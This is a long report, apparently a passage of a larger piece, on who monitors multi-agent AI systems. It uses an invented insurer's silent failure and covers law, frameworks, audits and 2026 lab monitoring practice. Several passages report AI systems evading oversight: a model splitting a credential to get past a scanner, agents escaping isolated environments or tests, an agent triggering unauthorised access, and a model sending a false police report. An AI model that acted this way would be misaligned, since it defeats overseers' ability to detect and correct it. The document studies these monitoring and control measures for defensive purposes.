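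Most of these agents do much less between human interventions than the invented insurer's agents, which make 60 tool calls without a person. But the survey counted the steps between interventions, not the length of the whole run, so a 60-step workflow in which a person approves the work after every eighth step would count as having fewer than ten. A step is also not necessarily one tool call. Even if the 60 systems were a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

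Frequent human intervention shortens the detection delay only if the person has the evidence to find the fault. If someone at the insurer had reviewed the case file after call 10, they would have seen a tidy summary of the policy that listed no exclusions. Unless they also opened the original policy, they would probably have approved the file, and the fault would have continued.

The figure for human checks is similarly limited because it counts any system whose outputs people check, whether they read every output or one in a hundred. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined an LLM judge with human checks. In the interviews, every team that used a judge also had people review its work. Two teams sent outputs with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of those with high scores.

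The random sample is the more important part of this arrangement for catching silent failures, because judges tend to give false successes high scores. Suppose 100 of 10,000 high-scoring outputs were wrong. A team that checked a random 5% of the 10,000 would read 500 outputs and could expect to find about five of the errors. That would reveal the problem and give a rough estimate of its size, but about 95 errors would still reach customers.

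One of the interviewed teams does work much like the insurance example. Its agents help clinicians get approval from insurers by looking up the patient's coverage, then reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifying risks. Pan and colleagues note that the team learns of mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals. Teams whose agents write code can find mistakes sooner because they can run the program and its tests immediately.

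Several teams limited the damage an agent could do instead of trying to detect every mistake. One agent writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Others work in a separate environment, where their changes must pass checks before taking effect. About half of the surveyed systems serve the organisation's own employees, who can often spot a bad answer before it reaches a customer. These limits help explain how agents reach production even though the teams regard reliability as their main difficulty.

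The teams rarely ran the repeated tests that would measure this reliability. Fifteen of the 20 had no fixed set of tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, expert opinion or comparisons between versions. Some kept using old models because a newer one had broken their workflow. A team without a fixed task set would have difficulty telling whether an update had made silent failures more common, because those failures would not produce feedback.

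The sample probably makes practice look more careful than it is. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks, and companies decided whether their teams could take part. The study also excludes systems that organisations had abandoned, some of which may have failed because nobody monitored them properly. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

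The results are also about a year old. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and organisations may since have allowed newer models to take more steps alone. The results do not show how often several agents work together. In the survey, 59% of systems used more than one model, but some of these may be single agents that send easy subtasks to a cheaper model.

Surveys and interviews record what teams say they do. A manager at an insurer might truthfully report that a person approves every payment, even though traces show that the approver spends four seconds on each claim and has never rejected one. Pan and colleagues are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could reveal such differences.

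## What laws and standards say about who must monitor

An organisation that uses agents can mostly decide how closely to monitor them. The main binding exception is the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which sets monitoring duties for high-risk AI systems, but those duties do not apply yet. Most other documents a company might consult, including Singapore's framework for agents and US banking guidance, are voluntary.

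The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. High-risk systems are mainly AI in products that need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

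### What a provider has to record and report

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The Act does not list the required fields for most systems, so it is unclear whether logs must include the content of every message and tool call. Without that content, nobody could find the omission at call 9 of the insurance claim.

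Article 72 also requires the provider to have a plan for monitoring the system after its release. The provider must collect and analyse performance data, which can come from deployers or other sources, for as long as the system is in use. Where relevant, it must analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring anyone to monitor a chain of agents, but the duty belongs to the provider of one system, who may see little of what other companies' agents do.

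Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. These are malfunctions that directly or indirectly cause death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but this is shortened to 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

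These reporting periods start only when someone becomes aware of a failure, so they don't shorten the detection delay, and a failure that nobody discovers never has to be reported. Under such a rule, the 15 days to report OpenAI's access to the Australian Medicare portal would have begun only when the company found the access, weeks after it happened.

### What a deployer has to watch

Article 26, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires a deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system following the provider's instructions for use and give the provider relevant information. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must also keep logs for at least six months and inform providers and authorities of risks or incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a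 risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that showing oversight exists takes more than an organisation chart. It looks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the events that trigger an intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Article 26 is less detailed, but a deployer without such records would struggle to prove that anyone was in charge.

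A deployer could meet these duties and still miss the omission at call 9. If the provider's instructions did not mention missing fields in handoffs, a deployer following them might not check for missing fields. The duty to keep logs also covers only those under the deployer's control. When another company runs one of the agents, the messages that agent received may exist only in that company's records.

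The Act also treats banks and insurers as having met the duty to monitor if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

### The postponed dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. Older compliance guides still give the previous general date, August 2, 2026.

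White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which includes Articles 12 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical effect before the same dates.

Under the Act's grace period, the high-risk duties generally apply to systems that were on the market before the relevant date only once their design changes significantly. A new language model or an additional agent might count as such a change, so the grace period may not cover an organisation that often updates its workflow for long.

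### Why the household claim falls outside

None of these duties would apply to the invented flood claim, even after 2027. Annex III covers insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for people in life and health insurance, which excludes household insurance and the payment of claims. VDE, a German technical association, describes the same limit for the impact assessment that the Act requires of some insurers.

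The classification depends on the system's purpose, not on the number of agents, the number of tool calls or the size of the payment. Many ordinary workflows, such as processing invoices or writing software, would fall outside it for the same reason.

An agent involved in one of the sensitive uses can also fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people or materially influence the decision. In a chain, this could exempt an agent that prepares documents, while the one that decides remains high-risk. But as in the flood claim, an intake agent can determine the result just by leaving something out. A provider seeking the exemption would have to consider what happens when the preparation goes wrong, as well as what the agent normally does.

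The household insurer still has duties under other law. Under the EU's Solvency II directive, insurers must have an effective system of governance and remain responsible for work they outsource. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority issued an opinion on insurance AI that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. The opinion advises national supervisors to expect record-keeping and human oversight in proportion to the risk.

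### When the agents come from several suppliers

If the insurer adapts its four agents to set premiums for individual health insurance, a high-risk use, its duties depend on how it obtained the system.

| Arrangement | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A software company sells the complete system for pricing health insurance | The software company | The insurer |
| The insurer builds the system for its own use on a rented language model | The insurer | The insurer |
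| The insurer buys general-purpose agents and gives them the new purpose | The insurer | The insurer |
| Four companies each supply an agent, and the insurer combines them into one pricing system | Probably the insurer, for the combined system | The insurer |

Article 25 treats a deployer as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Agent Liability EU, a website about the Act, warns that customised prompts, retrieval of company documents or fine-tuning could have this effect. That is possible, but the Act counts a modification as substantial only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Routine prompt changes would probably not meet this test.

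If the insurer becomes the provider, it takes on the logging, monitoring and reporting duties. The original provider must still give the insurer information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that supply models, tools or other components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The insurer could use such an agreement to obtain the logs of agents that other companies run.

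The Act does not specify whether cooperating agents count as one AI system or several, which affects how far the duties extend along the chain.

| Duty | Attaches to | Coverage of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | One AI system | Handoffs inside that system |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | One AI system | Its interactions with other AI systems, where relevant |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | One AI system | Harm that the system causes indirectly |
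| Oversight and monitoring in use (Article 26) | Each high-risk system that the deployer uses | No specific duty to check handoffs between systems |
| Agreements with suppliers (Article 25) | One high-risk system and its components | Suppliers whose products are part of that system |

If the four agents count as one system, the provider's logs and monitoring plan must cover the case file that passes between them. If they count as four systems, each provider could correctly record its own agent's actions without anyone comparing the case file with the original policy. The insurer would have to oversee every high-risk system in the chain, but the Act contains no separate duty to monitor the chain as a whole.

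### US measures for frontier developers

US rules on frontier AI, including Illinois SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, concern the companies that develop the most powerful models. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside audits at the companies that signed it. These measures contain little about companies that only use agents, and the insurer could not use them to determine who should check its handoffs.

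### Voluntary frameworks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance specifically for organisations that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA updated it to version 1.5 in May and made a further update on June 5. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the new version adds the risks of multi-agent systems and distinguishes the responsibilities of platform providers from those of companies that build systems or apps on the platforms. It also recommends controls on small modifications, because their effects can spread as a system becomes more complex.

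The framework suggests monitoring how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. An approver who accepts every claim within seconds would show up in both numbers. A low override rate alone would be ambiguous, since a very accurate agent would also produce one.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more general. Version 1.0 was published in 2023, before agents were common in business. It advises organisations to document who is responsible for managing AI risks, to monitor a system and its components while they are in use, and to decide who can switch the system off.

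ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. Outside auditors can certify compliance, and a customer can make certification a condition of a contract. The organisation has to assign roles, decide what to measure, audit its own processes and correct problems. A certificate is therefore evidence that the insurer has a monitoring process, but weak evidence that the process would find a missing exclusion.

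Banks have had more detailed guidance on monitoring their statistical models for years. In April 2026, US regulators replaced the main document, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends identifying the individuals responsible for each activity, from development to ongoing monitoring. It also advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share data. That advice would suit a chain of agents well, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

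The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, addressed agents separately on November 4. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework for its examiners and uses "super intelligence" as the new official term for AI. The six main topics in the framework itself include who monitors an agent and who is accountable for it (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

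| Guidance | Named owners | Monitoring | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, version 1.5 | Separate responsibilities for platform providers and for those who build on them | Logs, human override rates and response times | Human approval of agents' actions |
| NIST, version 1.0 | Documented roles, with executives responsible for decisions about risk | The system and its components while in use | Plans for incidents and for switching a system off |
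| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Roles and authority that top management assigns | Measures that the organisation chooses, with event logs | Ways to report concerns, correct problems and communicate incidents |
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 (excludes agents) | Individuals responsible for each activity | Regular checks that a model still performs as expected | Procedures for responding to problems |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Accountable executives and an owner for each use | Average performance and rare, harmful events | Thresholds for escalation and tested ways to suspend an agent |

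The OCC's framework comes closest to addressing silent failure. It covers the possibility that a system runs normally in technical terms while taking harmful actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. It also recommends that reviewers have enough expertise, information, authority and capacity to stop an agent. Even a senior reviewer would have lacked the information if they saw only the insurer's case file.

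The framework also covers what earlier sections called corrupt success. As quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it allows a bank to treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result appears reasonable.

Banks have reason to take the guidance seriously although it is voluntary. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* quoted an unnamed source who said AI now comes up in every bank examination. By October, regulators were asking whether banks could track and audit agents' decisions and shut the agents down, according to people cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that has no answer may face further questions, even though no rule prescribes a particular monitor. The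 OCC has no authority over the European insurer, but the insurer could use the same questions to examine its own workflow.

It would have to add a question about the chain as a whole. The OCC includes dependencies between systems among the factors for assessing a use of AI, but explicitly does not require banks to aggregate their AI risks. Mayer Brown advises banks to treat each agent in a supplier-run service as a separate use. This clarifies what each agent may do, but the insurer could then approve all four agents without making anyone responsible for the case file that passes between them. Adding an entry for the complete workflow, with its own owner, would close that gap.

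## How organisations divide the work of monitoring

An insurer that names an owner for the whole workflow still has to decide who monitors it day to day. This could be the product team that built the agents, a central platform team or security staff. Alternatively, risk and compliance staff could check on whichever team operates the workflow.

### Four teams that could do it

The product team usually knows the work best. At the insurer it would include people who have handled household claims, who are the most likely to find it odd that a policy has no exclusions. The team can also repair the format of the case file itself. But it would be checking its own decisions. Whoever made the exclusions field optional presumably saw no harm in it, so had no reason to set an alert for an empty field. If the insurer judges the team by how quickly it settles claims, every alert also counts against the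 team.

A central platform or reliability team runs the software that all the insurer's agents share, collects their traces and usually has someone on call at night. It can see handoffs between agents that different product teams built, and can add the same check to all of them at once. Its staff know whether a call returned on time, but probably not whether a household policy covers a river flood. A team watching dozens of workflows also tends to rely on measures that mean the same thing in each, such as error rates and run times, which were normal throughout the flood claim.

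Security operations staff have the most practice in emergencies. They often work in shifts, can cut off a system immediately and know how to reconstruct what happened. They are the best choice when an agent exceeds its permissions. In the flood claim, every agent used only the access it was meant to have, so security staff would have had nothing to respond to.

According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), an internal agent at Meta posted unrequested advice on a forum in March 2026, which set off a chain of events that gave engineers access to systems they were not authorised to see. Security staff could have spotted the unauthorised access, but judging the advice would have required someone who knew the subject.

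Security staff may also repair a system without asking what its agents were trying to do. OpenAI reports that its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that agents had brought down in July, but that the test still contained impossible tasks.

Risk and compliance staff would check that the operating team has a monitor, that it works and that someone acts on its alerts. They would not watch individual claims. Because they did not build the workflow and nobody judges them by its speed, they can more easily ask why no one compares the coverage decision with the original policy. But a review every few months comes too late to help with any particular claim, and reviewers who see only the operating team's reports will miss anything those reports omit.

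A large organisation will probably want a combination of teams, because each is strong where another is weak. It then has to make sure that dividing the work between them does not cause them to miss alerts or risks.

### The three-lines model

Many companies, especially in finance, coordinate such teams through the three-lines model. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors. Operating staff provide the service and manage its risks. Risk oversight staff, including legal and compliance teams, give them expert help and challenge what they do. Internal audit checks the work of both groups and reports directly to the board, so the board does not have to depend on what managers choose to tell it.

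In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) described how AI developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind could adopt the model. His main argument concerns gaps in risk management: a risk may have no owner, two teams may each assume the other is handling it, or the person responsible may lack the expertise, information or time to manage it. Assigning every risk to someone and having auditors look for unmanaged risks should reveal some of these gaps.

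Another of the best arguments, in Schuett's view, is that auditors can find safeguards that look good on paper but do not work. At the insurer, an internal auditor could delete the exclusions from a few test claims and see whether anyone noticed. The operating team could run the same test, but it might choose faults it already knew its monitor would catch.

Critics of the model have studied it mostly in banks. They object that operating staff often have more reason to pursue profit than to reduce risk, and that risk staff may be too close to the operating staff or lack the skills to challenge them. Extra layers also cost money and can create a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya on this last problem: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

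The most relevant objection for agents is that risk staff may not realise they see only what the operating team shows them. A monthly report listing every alert and its outcome would look complete but omit the flood claim, which raised no alert. Schuett replies that such criticisms identify real shortcomings but do not discredit the model as a whole, since much depends on how a company implements it. That reply is reasonable here, because the insurer could give its risk staff direct access to the traces and the policy database.

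The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% of all respondents and 96% of those at financial institutions said they had adopted it.

He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Perceptions are weak evidence, and nobody has shown that any of this carries over to agents. The insurer can use the model to look for gaps, but has no grounds to expect a particular drop in its failure rate.

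Schuett also warns that safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk, so a company that relies on them for this has to tell them that it is their responsibility. He advises against splitting the final responsibility between several executives, because this can dilute it.

### An owner for every agent but none for the chain

Suppose each of the insurer's four agents has a different owner, and all four review the flood claim afterwards. The intake agent's owner sees a correctly formatted case file. The coverage agent's owner sees a decision that follows from the case file. The other two owners see that the invoices add up and that the payment matches the approved amount. All four could honestly report that their agent had passed its checks, even though the insurer paid €8,400 it did not owe.

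Reviewing the coverage agent more carefully would not have helped. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states formally that if two runs leave exactly the same record but only one has gone wrong, no monitor that reads only that record can judge both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help either. The coverage agent receives identical case files for a policy that never had a flood exclusion and for one that lost its exclusion at call 9. Only outside information, here the original policy, can distinguish the two.

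Li and colleagues conclude that checks on each component cannot replace a check on the whole system, and that the results have to reach someone who can act on them. This is convincing as a point about information, but it does not show how often organisations leave a chain without an owner.

The few known cases suggest that sometimes nobody is responsible for monitoring, but none fits perfectly. Axios reports that two groups at OpenAI noticed the improvised message board a month apart. The problem there may have been poor communication rather than a lack of clear responsibility. A lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, shows a similar gap between companies. According to *Governing at Machine Speed*, Workday argued that it only provided software, while employers assumed that Workday was handling compliance.

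When one team builds and runs all four agents, its manager owns the chain by default. The claim is more plausible for workflows that combine agents from several departments or suppliers. Li and colleagues argue that responsibility has to match actual control and authority, since people who lack evidence, time or power may otherwise be blamed for failures they could not prevent. If the insurer made its head of household claims the owner of the chain, that person would need access to the full traces, the right to change the format of the case file and the power to stop payments.

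*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for a register of agents because an agent keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on, and the agent stores that person's instruction but not the purpose behind it. Each entry in the insurer's register, including the one for the complete workflow, could list an owner, a purpose and a date on which the insurer switches the agents off unless someone renews the entry.

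### What the surveys measure

Good data on who is responsible for monitoring agents are scarce, and some of the most quotable figures come from organisations with something to sell. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a March 2026 survey by EY, a consultancy that sells advice on AI risk, and the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a standard for AI agents. In that survey, 38% of organisations said they monitored AI traffic end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs, but only 17% said they monitored interactions between agents.

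If both percentages refer to the same organisations, more than half of those that claimed end-to-end monitoring did not monitor messages between their agents. Some of them may use only single agents and so have no such messages to monitor. The figures also cover what organisations monitor but not which team does it.

*Who Can Say No?* cites another 2026 survey, which a vendor of control tools commissioned. In it, 82% of organisations reported discovering unapproved agents at work, and about a fifth had a procedure for shutting old agents down. The paper advises treating the survey as rough. The vendor benefits when agents appear out of control, and a single forgotten test agent could put a large organisation among the 82%.

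The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found that only five had comprehensive data for each AI use. The review covered AI in general, not agents specifically, but an agency that cannot list its AI systems is unlikely to have assigned an owner to each one.

Academic work on the question relies mainly on interviews. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners say they fear agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. They also say deployers struggle to oversee every agent and every decision. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses 27 interviews with technical, legal and other experts to develop a theory of why nobody ends up accountable for AI. These studies help explain how responsibility gets lost, but they are too small to show how common the problem is.

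### What AI laboratories changed in 2026

The laboratories have published more about their monitoring than most companies have. The changes they describe mainly concern agents that exceed their permissions, not ordinary mistakes, but they show who receives an alert and what happens next.

OpenAI changed how it monitored one internal model after a number of incidents. In one, the model split a login credential so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The company therefore added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue.

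This arrangement has the same weakness as the product team's, because the person who decides also wants the result. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with its new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This result is encouraging but not strong evidence, because replayed runs do not always go the same way.

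The rules became stricter after the Hugging Face attack. Under the system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, activity continued by default, and the on-call staff needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

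A real case in September suggests the system can work quickly. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to OpenAI, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1. In July, by contrast, the monitors for this kind of behaviour were not running on the tests where the attack began.

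OpenAI monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, but Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that alerts to staff are switched off for this monitoring. For other monitoring outside frontier training, alerts operate only during working hours. An insurer whose alerts also operate only during working hours could have its software hold any flagged payment until the next morning.

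OpenAI also plans to rely on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September it called them an "aspirational north star" and limited its guidelines to one stage of training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, with a safety review before each new stage of development. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The wording does not establish whether these safety cases meet the standard OpenAI had called an aspiration seven weeks earlier.

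Anthropic's best-known change was to temporarily move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The change was not a response to the summer's incidents, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of the security effort to early April, months before the investigation that uncovered those incidents.

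Even with an effort of this size, Anthropic concedes that it missed evaluations, above all those that outside companies ran. It had generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards. It has since added a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape from a test before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about flawed training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. Such warnings are of little use if the person who receives them can dismiss them without anyone checking.

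| Change | Status, by the company's own account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: a monitor that reads whole sequences of actions | In use for a long-running internal model by July 20 |
| OpenAI: three teams receive serious alerts and pause by default | In force by August 18 for training and tests with tools on its stronger models |
| OpenAI: safety cases | An aspiration on September 29, "introduced" by November 18 |
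| Anthropic: about 150 engineers reassigned | Began in April, temporary, largely complete by early summer |
| Anthropic: blocking escape attempts during tests | In use by August 31 |
| Anthropic: similar controls on high-risk training tasks | Partly in use on August 31, with an updated version planned |
| Anthropic: stricter criteria for dismissing warnings | Under way on August 31 |
| Both: outside evaluators embedded in the company | Pledged in September |

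Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge on embedded evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. These evaluators would work inside the company, whereas earlier outside reviews were short. METR and Redwood Research, for example, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Schuett expects independent auditors to find gaps of this kind.

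Evaluators also need information and people who will talk to them. According to METR (2026), during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out gaps. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them says in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* that managers told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and denies that it dismissed them for raising concerns. The public evidence does not settle the dispute, but other employees may now be more cautious with outside evaluators.

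### Error budgets and random audits

Whoever monitors a workflow needs to know how many failures are too many. Reliability engineers usually set a service target, such as 99.5% of runs ending correctly in a month, and call the remainder the error budget. If the insurer handles 20,000 claims a month, that target allows 100 failures. When the team has used up the budget, it normally stops making other changes and repairs the workflow. The insurer could also send more claims to people until the failure rate falls.

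The budget works only if someone counts all the failures. Crashes, confirmed alerts and justified complaints are easy to count. Silent failures use up the budget too, but a dashboard that omits them could show 20 failures in a month that had 300.

To estimate the missing number, the insurer has to audit a random sample of the claims that nobody has flagged. For each one, a person would read the original policy and decide the claim again without relying on the case file. By the 3/n rule, 600 audits without a failure support an upper bound of only about 0.5% on the rate of silent failures, which is the entire failure budget. If complaints and alerts had already revealed 40 failures, the budget would leave room for only 60 silent ones, or about 0.3% of the remaining claims, and the insurer would need about 1,000 audits without a failure.

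A workflow with 50 silent failures a month, half the failure budget, would still fail to produce 600 clean audits about 78% of the time. One failure in 600 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.17% and an upper limit of about 0.8%, so the workflow could be well within its target or well outside it. The insurer should therefore decide beforehand what it will do after one, two or three failures, instead of arguing about each result.

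At ten minutes per claim, 600 audits would take 100 hours. Spreading them over three months would cut the monthly work to a third, but the combined result would be of little use if the insurer changed the workflow during that time, and a sudden rise in failures would take longer to detect.

Under a single budget, a wrong date in a letter also counts the same as a wrong payment of €8,400. The insurer could set a separate, much smaller budget for wrong payments, check every payment above a certain amount and audit a random sample of the rest. It would then have to calculate each group's failure rate separately, because large payments would otherwise distort the average.

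OpenAI uses a similar random check. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automatic screening to the next stage. This can reveal failures the first stage misses. But the next reviewer is a language model, so failures both stages miss remain hidden unless a person also audits some runs.

Sampling is much better for estimating a failure rate than for catching a particular failure. Anthropic reviewed 0.2% of the runs in part of its traffic, according to Diario TI, so any single bad run there had a 1 in 500 chance of being selected. At the insurer's volume, the same rate would mean 40 audits a month, and 40 clean audits are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%. Diario TI also describes a false report that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18, which the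 company discovered 72 days later, on September 28.

### Dividing the work for the household claim

The insurer could make the head of household claims the owner of the whole workflow and have a claims specialist and a platform engineer on duty for alerts. Security staff would also receive alerts about access that an agent should not have. Risk staff would check a sample of the alerts that others had dismissed, and internal audit would run the test with deleted exclusions once or twice a year.

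Adding a person does not guarantee better decisions. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. The insurer should therefore record how often its specialists correct a wrong decision and how often they overturn a right one.

The table is for a system in which a program compares the case file with the original policy after call 9. The threshold, the 15 minutes and the division of roles are only examples, but each task has a named person or team who can carry it out.

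| Task | Who does it | In the flood claim |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | The head of household claims, with the agreement of risk staff | At most 100 failed claims in 20,000, and no payment while the case file and the original policy differ |
| Receive the alert | The claims specialist on duty, or the platform engineer if nobody responds within 15 minutes | The alert shows the two versions of the policy side by side |
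| Stop the workflow | Either of them, without asking a manager; only the head of household claims may restart it | Software holds the €8,400 until a person decides |
| Investigate | The platform engineer and a claims specialist, with risk staff reviewing their findings | They find the optional exclusions field and search for earlier claims with the same gap |
| Inform those affected | Claims staff tell the customer; compliance staff decide whether to tell the supervisory authority | The customer learns that the claim is under review or, if the money has already gone out, that the insurer made a mistake and what it will do next |
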